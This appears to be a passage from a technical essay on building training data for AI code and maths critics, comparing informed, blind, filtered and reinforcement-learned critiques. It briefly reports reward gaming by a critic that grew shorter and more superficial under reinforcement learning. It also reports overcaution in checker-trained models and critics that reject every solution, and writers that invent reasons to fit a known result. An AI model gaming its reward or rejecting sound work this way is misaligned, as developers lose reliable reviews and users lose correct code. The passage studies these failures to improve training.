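### Programmers who had already seen the faulty line

Localization scores are based on the assumption that identifying the right line is most of the work. Parnin and Orso (2011) tested this in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* by asking graduate students to fix one bug in a Tetris game and one in a library for reading XML files. Some students had a tool that ranked the program's statements by suspicion, based on which statements ran in failing and passing tests. Clicking a statement opened the code at that line.

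Ten of the 24 students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement, but only one of them stopped using the tool there. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average, and Parnin and Orso calculate that students spent 61% of their time inspecting statements after they had already seen the faulty one. Moving the faulty statement up or down the list did not significantly change how long the tasks took. In the XML task it moved from 83rd to 16th place, and the group with the better list was, if anything, slower.

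The students also jumped around the list instead of reading it in order, looking for statements that fitted their own theories. Several gave up on the tool in the XML task after too many false leads. Many wanted to know why a statement was on the list.

The students may have spent some of the extra ten minutes confirming a correct idea, like Vessey's programmer who took 25 minutes to satisfy himself that he had found the bug. The sample was also small, with only two bugs. But the result fits the research on the curse of knowledge, since the line alone didn't make the bug clear to most of these students, though it seems clear to someone who already knows the bug.

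A critique should be more useful than a ranked list because it gives a reason. For `last_k_mean`, the most useful reason is probably the blind reviewer's test, since anyone can run it. If the flagged line is correct, a reason without such a test can be worse than no reason, because the reader has to refute an argument as well as inspect the code.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

The most detailed account of a critic in everyday use is OpenAI's December 2025 description of the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Its developers favour precision over recall, and their formula for weighing a finding, *pS* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *V*, implies a threshold. A finding is worth reporting only if

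$$p > \frac{D+V}{S+D}$$

For example, if a correct finding saves 4 units of effort, a false alarm does 2 units of damage and checking takes 1 unit, the threshold for reporting is 0.5. A critic that is 90% sure would report the finding and expect a gain of 2.4 units. But if the true probability is only 0.32, because errors are rarer than in training, the reader loses about 1.1 units on average, even though the other values in the formula are correct.

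Developers can instruct the model to report only the most certain and serious problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between. Like the volume knob in the security study, these instructions trade false alarms against missed problems. Better information can reduce both. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

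Running a test gives a critic evidence about whether the suspect lines are wrong, whereas an instruction only changes how confident it must be before reporting an error. But tools can also cause false alarms. In the citation study, database access more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate, because the model tended to flag a paper as soon as one database didn't list it. Critics therefore need to know what a failed lookup or a failed test proves.

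Trębacz and colleagues give several figures from use:

- Authors respond to the reviewer's comments with a code change in 52.7% of cases inside OpenAI.
- The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people.
- By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

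These figures show that developers found about half of the comments worth acting on, which is a more demanding test than a rater's preference. None of them measures the reviewer's precision, though, because an author may ignore a correct but minor comment, or accept a wrong one because the suggested change does no harm. People who react to a comment are also a selected group.

Even experts find it difficult to measure precision directly. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that experienced engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Some apparent false alarms are therefore real errors that nobody has confirmed, and a developer who penalizes every unconfirmed report may teach a critic to stop reporting the hardest bugs. She also warned that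 people may come to trust the reviewer too much and treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

The team also varied how much the reviewer could reason before answering. Even with a small budget, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that earlier reviews had confirmed. A larger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. This fits the idea that a critic uses its private reasoning to rule out suspected errors, but the test included only known problems, so it didn't measure whether new findings were right.

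### Checkers that work only during training

OpenAI uses different checkers to train its code-writing models, and it accepts more false alarms from them. Nobody has to read their reports, so a false alarm doesn't waste anyone's attention or reduce their trust. Good work only has to get a higher reward than bad work on average.

Suppose a model writes one correct and one faulty solution to the same task, and a checker catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 10% of clean answers. The checker flags only the faulty solution with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and only the correct one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If it wrongly flagged 40% of clean answers, these probabilities would be 0.48 and 0.08, so a reward based on its flags would still favour the correct solution six times as often as the faulty one. This comparison doesn't depend on how common errors are, but if the same checker reviewed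 work in which errors were rare, most of its flags would be false alarms.

This tolerance has a limit, because the calculation assumes that false alarms are random. If a checker objects to every negative index, the model it trains will learn to avoid negative indices even when they are correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily to satisfy its checker may become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users.

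A training-time checker can also use extra information about the task, such as what the code was supposed to do in cases the request left open. If the checker always has a reference solution, critiques written with that solution in view are realistic examples for it. The examples no longer match how the checker is used when a developer gives it to people who have no reference solution.

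## Ways to build critique data and how they compare

A critic can learn from critiques whose writer had a reference solution, even if the critic will have to work without one. Developers have also given writers test results, had models write critiques without such help and discarded the failed ones, and rewarded critics for correct findings. These methods differ both in what the writer knows and in how many of the critiques are correct, so a difference between two critics is hard to attribute to foreknowledge alone.

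### SCRIT: a reference solution for the writer only

The best case for foreknowledge comes from SCRIT, a method by Tang and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, reference solutions to mathematics problems, had it critique other solutions to those problems, and then trained it on its own critiques. No person or stronger model wrote any of the critiques, so the model can't have improved by copying a better critic. The solutions it critiqued came from seven other models, and the team kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution.

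The model works in four stages. It first notes the key concepts, critical steps and likely pitfalls in the reference solution. The other three stages produce the text the critic will learn from: comments on each step, a verdict, and a correction that keeps the student's approach up to the error. When the student's solution is correct, the reference is a different correct solution, so the model always has a reference and still has to decide whether the student made a mistake. *Double-Checker* (2025) gives its writer more foreknowledge. It uses one prompt for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, so the writer knows from the start whether there is an error.

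Some of SCRIT's critiques approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. The reference showed that the solution was wrong, but these critiques hadn't found the error. A critic trained to imitate them would learn to reject answers for no visible reason.

To remove these critiques, the team added a step called self-validation. The model reads the correction without the reference, and the team keeps the critique only if the model finds no errors in the correction. About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for simple school problems but only 27.1% for olympiad problems.

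The model that wrote the correction also judges it, so the check isn't independent. The answers the team treated as correct were also sometimes wrong. Human reviewers found about 85% of them right in a sample of 100 problems. When such an answer is wrong, a writer may invent an error in a sound solution, as the models in the physics study did.

The final data had 170,000 examples. Half contained correct solutions, and none included the reference solution or the writer's analysis of it. Training raised the share of cases in which the critic's correction reached the right answer from 39.7% to 50.0% on wrong solutions, from 57.7% to 62.1% on a balanced mix, and from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions.

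These figures allow a rough estimate for correct solutions. If the wrong half of the balanced mix was as hard as the set of wrong solutions, accuracy on the correct half was

$$2\times 57.7-39.7=75.7\%$$

before training and 2 × 62.1 − 50.0 = 74.2% afterwards. The critic seems to have become much better at handling faulty solutions and slightly more likely to spoil correct ones. The assumption about difficulty may be wrong, and a drop of 1.5 points is small.

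### SCRIT against blind critiques and inserted bugs

Tang and colleagues trained critics on two other kinds of critique. In the blind version, the model criticized solutions without a reference. In the other, it inserted a bug into a correct solution and then criticized the result. The F1 score in the table is the team's stricter version of the ProcessBench score, which requires a successful correction but accepts an error location one step away from the labelled one.

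| Training data | Correction accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Blind critiques | Levelled off at 55.1% | Levelled off at 38.7 |
| Critiques of inserted bugs | Fell to 49.0% | Unstable |
| Critiques with a reference, 10,000 examples | 56.8% | 40.2 |
| Critiques with a reference, 170,000 examples | 58.3% | 45.1 |

Training on critiques of inserted bugs made the model worse at correction. The inserted bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. This version changed both the errors and what the critique writer knew, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of foreknowledge.

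The comparison with blind critiques is more informative because the team used the same problems and solutions, but it still doesn't isolate foreknowledge. The blind writer often approved wrong solutions, so the critic learned from false verdicts. Access to the reference also made the informed writer right more often, which could explain the whole advantage. The writing procedure differed too, since only the informed writer began by analysing a solution. Self-validation would also help blind critiques less, because a model that misses an error while writing is likely to miss it again while checking.

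The result shows that informed critiques can be better training data than unfiltered blind ones, at least for a model that makes many mistakes as a blind critic. Any harm from copying informed critiques was smaller here than the benefit of correct verdicts.

Tang and colleagues also varied the share of faulty solutions in sets of 10,000 examples. Accuracy was 55.1% and F1 was 38.1 when three-quarters of the solutions were correct, both lower than with an even mix. When three-quarters were faulty, accuracy was 56.6% and F1 was 41.0, about the same as the even mix. They suggest that faulty solutions give the critic more practice at finding errors. But F1 gives equal weight to faulty and correct solutions, so a developer whose critic will review mostly correct work can't conclude that more faulty examples are better.

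### Telling the writer not to mention the answer

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also showed their critique writer a reference solution, but told it not to mention the solution. They kept only critiques with the right verdict. The instruction removes phrases such as "the official solution gives 12", but the writer can still use the answer to decide which step to doubt. People have similar trouble ignoring an outcome they already know.

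The team used its critics to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer was right 55.7% of the time. A critic trained only to copy the informed critiques reached 55.5%, and further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 58.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%, in that order.

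Copying informed critiques therefore added almost nothing by itself for this purpose, but it was useful preparation for reinforcement learning, because the original model was too poor a critic to learn much from rewards. Most of the available solutions were wrong, and a critic trained on them with reinforcement learning tended to call every solution wrong, so the team had to balance the data.

### Critiques written from test results

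For code, a writer can know how a program behaves without knowing where the error is. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this kind of foreknowledge in their CTRL method, described in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They ran each program on tests and gave the writer a hint based on the results. If the program passed, they asked for brief praise. If it failed every test, they suggested starting again. If it failed only some, they showed the writer the error message and the failing test, much as Vessey's programmers saw the faulty report.

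The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that had written the critiques, to reproduce them without the hints. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, rewarding a critique if another copy of the model could use it to write a program that passed all the tests.

On hard programming problems, 7.88% of the first attempts were correct. The next table shows the results after one critique and one revision. The last column is the share of initially correct programs that the revision broke, calculated by dividing the share of all programs it broke by 7.88%.

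| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed (% of all) | Correct programs broken (% of all) | Share of correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, blind | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
| Untrained, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on critiques written from test results, now blind | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |

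The untrained model never caused a correct program to break when it could see the test results. A critic trained to copy such critiques, but working without test results, fixed more wrong programs than before and also broke more correct ones. One would expect this from copying critiques based on information the critic can't see. Reinforcement learning prevented most of this breakage.

The comparison lacks a critic trained on blind critiques, so imitation itself could be the problem, regardless of what the writer knew. The percentages of broken programs rest on few cases because few first attempts were correct. Imitation did improve the critic's verdicts, raising its average F1 for telling passing from failing programs from 61.2 to 68.6, so the harm must lie at least partly in its advice or in how the other model used that advice.

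### Teachers who keep close to what the student could know

An older method is meant to limit how much of the teacher's knowledge appears in its corrections. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, trained agents to act in a simulated household, shop online and write computer commands. The agents learned from a teacher that corrected their attempts using information hidden from them. In one household task, the teacher knew that a phone was on a particular desk. It told the agent to search the desks before the drawers because phones are often on desks, without mentioning that it knew where the phone was.

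Their analysis makes the trade-off explicit. If *J* is total performance over *T* steps, the best student π satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\text{teacher})}{T}-H\,(\varepsilon+\gamma)$$

*ε* measures how far the teacher's actions differ from the best possible without the hidden information, *H* how hard it is to recover from mistakes, and *γ* how much the student still has to learn. More hidden information makes the teacher perform better but usually increases *ε*.

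They tested this in the household game with five teachers, each prompted to use the hidden information more freely than the last. Before these corrections, the student completed 65.7% of the tasks. After one round, it completed 73.1% with the most restrained teacher, 91% with the middle one and 5.22% with the most open one, whose corrections openly relied on the hidden information.

The middle teacher used its knowledge to choose a good action, then gave a reason that the student could have thought of. It didn't have to act uninformed, so its success doesn't conflict with the finding that telling informed people or models to do so doesn't work well. For `last_k_mean`, a writer could use knowledge of the planted bug to choose `k=2` as a test, and justify the choice by saying that tests should use a *k* smaller than the length of the list.

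These students were agents, which can look elsewhere after trying the wrong drawer, whereas a critic may get only one attempt at a report. The models are also old, with GPT-4o as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student.

### Blind critiques that survive a check

A developer can also have a model write critiques without telling it about any errors, then keep only the critiques that turn out to be right. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model checked solutions step by step. The team kept a critique only if it was under a length limit and its verdict on every step matched human annotators' labels. This produced 1,000 critiques covering about 8,000 steps.

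Training on these critiques improved models of several sizes. Some of the gain came from correcting faults such as repeating the same check endlessly or solving the problem from scratch. The kept critiques still contain second thoughts, and one published example from a trained critic includes a question about whether a step is accurate, followed by the conclusion that it is.

If the critic learns from its own filtered critiques, we can calculate how far the filter moves the data from what it already writes. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes critique *c* for some answer, and *s* the share of its critiques that pass. The kept critiques have probability *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)/*s*, and the rest have probability zero. The distance between the two distributions, in the same measure as the imitation loss, is

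$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{c}q(c)\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}=\log\frac{1}{s}$$

At a pass rate of 0.25, keeping only the critiques that pass moves them 2 bits from the blind model's usual writing. That is as much information as a choice among four equally likely options, and very little over a critique of a thousand tokens. An informed writer can move much further. A remark that the blind model would make once in a million attempts is about 20 bits from its usual writing. When a different model learns from the kept critiques, this calculation doesn't include the distance between the two models.

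A small distance doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because lucky guesses also pass the check. If the three suspect lines have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a writer who picks a line in proportion to these odds is right 38% of the time. If the developer allows one attempt per answer and discards the failures, about 66% of the remaining critiques name the most likely line. But if the developer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, every answer gets a critique that names the true line. The three lines then appear in 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, just as they would if the writer had known the error. Filtering a blind writer's attempts this way can therefore produce critiques that locate errors as confidently as an informed writer's.

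The filter does favour real searches, because they succeed more often. In the earlier example, a critique based on a test of the first line would pass twice as often as a guess.

Checking a critic's verdict on every step filters out more lucky guesses than checking only its final verdict. A critic that tossed a coin for each of eight steps would get all eight verdicts right once in 256 attempts, but the final verdict right half the time. When Khalifa and colleagues compared the two filters, checking only the final verdict kept 128,000 critiques, about twice as many as checking every step, but the critic trained on them was substantially worse. They acknowledge that bad reasoning can pass even the stricter filter.

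Their critic also tended to give scores close to 0 or 1, and once it had marked a step as wrong, it became more likely to reject later ones. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, though here the writer had no foreknowledge.

The check also removes every failed search. A critique can pass if the reviewer suspects the slice, finds that it is fine and moves on to the denominator, but not if the reviewer stops at the slice. The training data therefore contains no completed mistakes followed by a correction unless the developer adds them.

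*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model criticize each step twice. The second critique either checks the step in another way or looks for flaws in the first critique. The team keeps a solution only if all the second verdicts match human labels, then merges the two critiques of each step. In the final data, the first critique had missed the error in 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and had wrongly rejected 738 correct steps. These examples show a critic recovering from a miss or withdrawing a false alarm, but together they make up less than 5% of all steps.

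Training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 of these solutions raised its average F1 score from 34.1 to 54.1 across six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench. The critiques came from a model ten times larger, so part of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model.

### Adding foreknowledge only when blind attempts fail

Filtering favours errors that the writer can already find, because a hard answer drops out of the data if every attempt at it fails. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the writer more help only after it fails. The paper's critics predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program will improve its results, using five verdicts that range from a big win to a loss.

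Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote eight blind critiques of each proposal. If any reached the right verdict, the team kept one of those. If all eight were wrong, the team ruled out the most common wrong verdict and asked for eight more. If those were all wrong too, the team revealed the true result and asked for reasoning that fitted it. The three stages supplied 44.4%, 31.6% and 23.9% of the data.

Eight attempts at five verdicts leave a lot of room for luck. If a writer chose a verdict at random each time, at least one of eight would be right with probability

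$$1-0.8^8\approx 0.83$$

So a right verdict among the eight is weak evidence that the writer understood the proposal. In the last stage, the writer has to explain a result it repeatedly failed to predict, which is when one would most expect it to invent reasons to fit the outcome.

Training on the combined data nevertheless raised the accuracy of a model with 9 billion parameters from 41.3% to 55.6% on a simpler test with three verdicts, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. The team didn't report on critics trained on each stage separately, so it is unclear whether the critiques written with the results revealed helped or hurt.

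### Rewarding correct findings

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critique and gets a reward if the result is right, so nobody has to write a model answer. With the three suspect lines, a critic that always names the most likely one earns more rewards than one that names each line in proportion to its probability, as the best imitator does. Training therefore pushes the critic toward always naming the most likely line, and it also rewards any test that improves the critic's chance of being right.

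A simple reward doesn't correct how certain the wording is, however. "The second line is wrong" and "the second line is probably wrong" get the same reward if the second line is faulty. A reward based on the Brier score would distinguish them if the critic also stated a probability.

After training on copied critiques, the DeepCritic model received a reward for naming the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. Its average score on the same six sets rose from 54.1 to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled solutions, and to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled ones. Automatic labelling takes computing time but no human labour. To find the first error, the team had a model complete each solution many times from different steps and looked for the point after which no attempt reached the right answer.

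*RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained only on written critiques produced superficial critiques with too little checking. It used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct verdict and one for a critique that helped another model fix the solution. The critic's training labels covered only whole solutions, yet it located faulty steps better than models trained on labels for each step. *Critique-RL* (2025) likewise trains critics to tell right answers from wrong ones and to give useful feedback.

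The clearest comparison between reinforcement learning and filtered imitation, which trains only on the model's successful attempts, comes from code. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a group of two to five. For 14-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning reached an average accuracy of 80.5%, against 67.2% for filtered imitation, but each training step cost about $37 instead of $13. Filtered imitation also became unstable in larger models. Failed attempts evidently contain useful information, although this task didn't require the critic to locate an error.

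Critics can also learn to exploit a reward. Bai and colleagues had one version of their critic reason freely and another compare the two programs on a fixed list of criteria. After imitation training, the two critics were almost equally accurate, at 54.6% and 55.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the structured critic's accuracy to 60.7% but lowered the free one's to 40.3%, as its analyses became shorter and more superficial.

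Rewarding a critic when its feedback improves a text can credit it wrongly. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that a strong writer may improve a text without following the critique, and a weak one may fail to use good advice. In their tests, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revising models did better with the same critiques. The team therefore had a model judge whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This credits the critic more accurately, but the judge can also make mistakes.

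### Blind human reviewers with recorded searches

The most realistic data would come from people who review ordinary answers without knowing whether anything is wrong. They would record what they inspected, which tests they ran and when they changed their minds. Some of the answers would be correct, so the data would also include searches that end with no error reported. The critic that Saunders and colleagues trained on blind critiques had no such searches in its training data.

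This approach takes a lot of reviewers' time because most reviews find no errors. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each code critique. At that rate, if a fifth of the answers are faulty and a reviewer finds half of the errors, only one review in ten finds a real error, and each error found takes more than eight hours of reviewing. The other nine reviews are still useful if the answers are correct, but on average one of them will have missed an error.

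A developer can't tell that review from the others without more information. Someone with a reference solution or test results could check the verdicts afterwards, as long as they didn't rewrite the reviewer's account. Giving each reviewer a few answers with known errors would also show how much they miss.

Developers can also test whether a critique is useful. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people reviewing video captions must write critiques that lead a model to the corrected caption, so they have to mention every error and explain how to fix it. If the data includes a record of the reviewer's search, the developer would have to apply this test only to the final report. A reviewer who edits the record until it produces the right correction will probably remove the wrong turns.

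### Cost, correctness and realism

The table compares how well each method suits a critic that will have to work without foreknowledge of the error. The judgements are broad, and a careful team could do better than the table indicates for its method.

| Method | Cost | Correctness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who inserts an error explains it | Human time for every error | High for the inserted error, but the writer may overlook others | Artificial errors and no search |
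| A model writes beside a reference solution | Low once reference solutions exist | Better verdicts than blind writing, but often the wrong location | Natural errors, with most of the search missing |
| A model writes from test results | Low once tests exist | As reliable as the tests | Natural errors with a visible symptom |
| A model writes blind, and a filter removes failures | About 1/*s* attempts for each kept critique, plus labels | Verdicts match the labels, but the reasons may be wrong | Natural errors and real searches, without the failures |
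| Reinforcement learning rewards correct findings | Much computing time, plus labels | Depends on what the reward can check | The critic searches under its real conditions |
| People review blind and record their searches | Highest in human time | Reviewers miss errors, so someone must check | Closest to ordinary review |

Developers usually combine several methods. CTRL, DeepCritic and the critics trained by Bai and colleagues all learn first from written critiques and then through reinforcement learning, which improved on the first stage in each case. This limits how much the writer's foreknowledge matters in the finished critic, since later rewards can correct some of what it learned by imitation. The first stage still matters, because a critic that never tries a useful test can't be rewarded for it.

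### Using foreknowledge to grade critiques

Knowing the error in advance makes it easier to judge whether a critique is right, but critiques written with that knowledge may teach AI critics unrealistic detection. One solution is to have the critic write without knowing the error and tell only the grader what it is. OpenAI did much the same with CriticGPT, whose raters knew about the planted bug.

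*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a more detailed form of this idea for critiques that compare two responses. Human critiques supply a fixed list of points, and a separate model marks each point as correctly covered, contradicted or missing. If the list includes a wrong multiplication in the second response, a critique that only calls that response "less detailed" doesn't get credit, even if its verdict is right.

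If all of the critic's attempts fail, however, the same method gives it the diagnosis and has it revise its critique, so critiques of the hardest cases are revised with foreknowledge of the error. This is a reasonable way to keep hard examples, but it has the same risk as revealing the result to Gemini.

A grader also seems to need a description of the error, not just a correct answer. Maniparambil and colleagues repeated their test of teachers that only score a student's words, this time on solutions where people had labelled the first wrong step. Teachers given a reference solution again barely reacted at the error, while those given a critique did react when it pointed to the right place.

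A fixed list gives the grader no way to judge claims that aren't on it. For `last_k_mean`, the list would contain only the wrong denominator, so a critique that named it and added three imaginary problems would cover the whole list. If the grader penalized every additional claim, it would also penalize a critic for noticing the real problem at `k=0`. The grader needs a way to check new claims, such as by running a test the critic proposes, and some claims will have to remain undecided.

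Grading with foreknowledge of the error also can't teach the critic a search it never attempts. If all of the critic's critiques of a forty-file change are wrong, they all get the same low grade and the critic learns nothing from them. In that case, a few hints written with knowledge of the error may be worth the risk. Hints about where to look or what to test are preferable because they leave the critic to find the error itself.

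### Whether anyone has tested foreknowledge alone

A direct test would compare two sets of critiques of the same errors, with equally correct verdicts and locations, and vary only whether the writers knew about the errors beforehand. None of the studies described here does this. Earlier work on reference-guided grading, in which the grader sees a correct solution, may offer a closer comparison. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used this technique.

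Of the experiments above, SCRIT comes closest to isolating the effect of foreknowledge, because its informed and blind writers criticized the same solutions. But the informed critiques were also more often correct. Bai and colleagues gave one writer three levels of foreknowledge, but gave it more help only on harder proposals. CTRL tested a critic before and after training it to imitate informed critiques, but didn't train a second critic on blind ones for comparison.

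Making the two sets equally correct is difficult. Blind writers can explain only the errors they find, so a fair comparison would leave out the errors that only informed writers can explain. Those errors are where foreknowledge adds the most to the data and where a critic is most likely to learn to guess.
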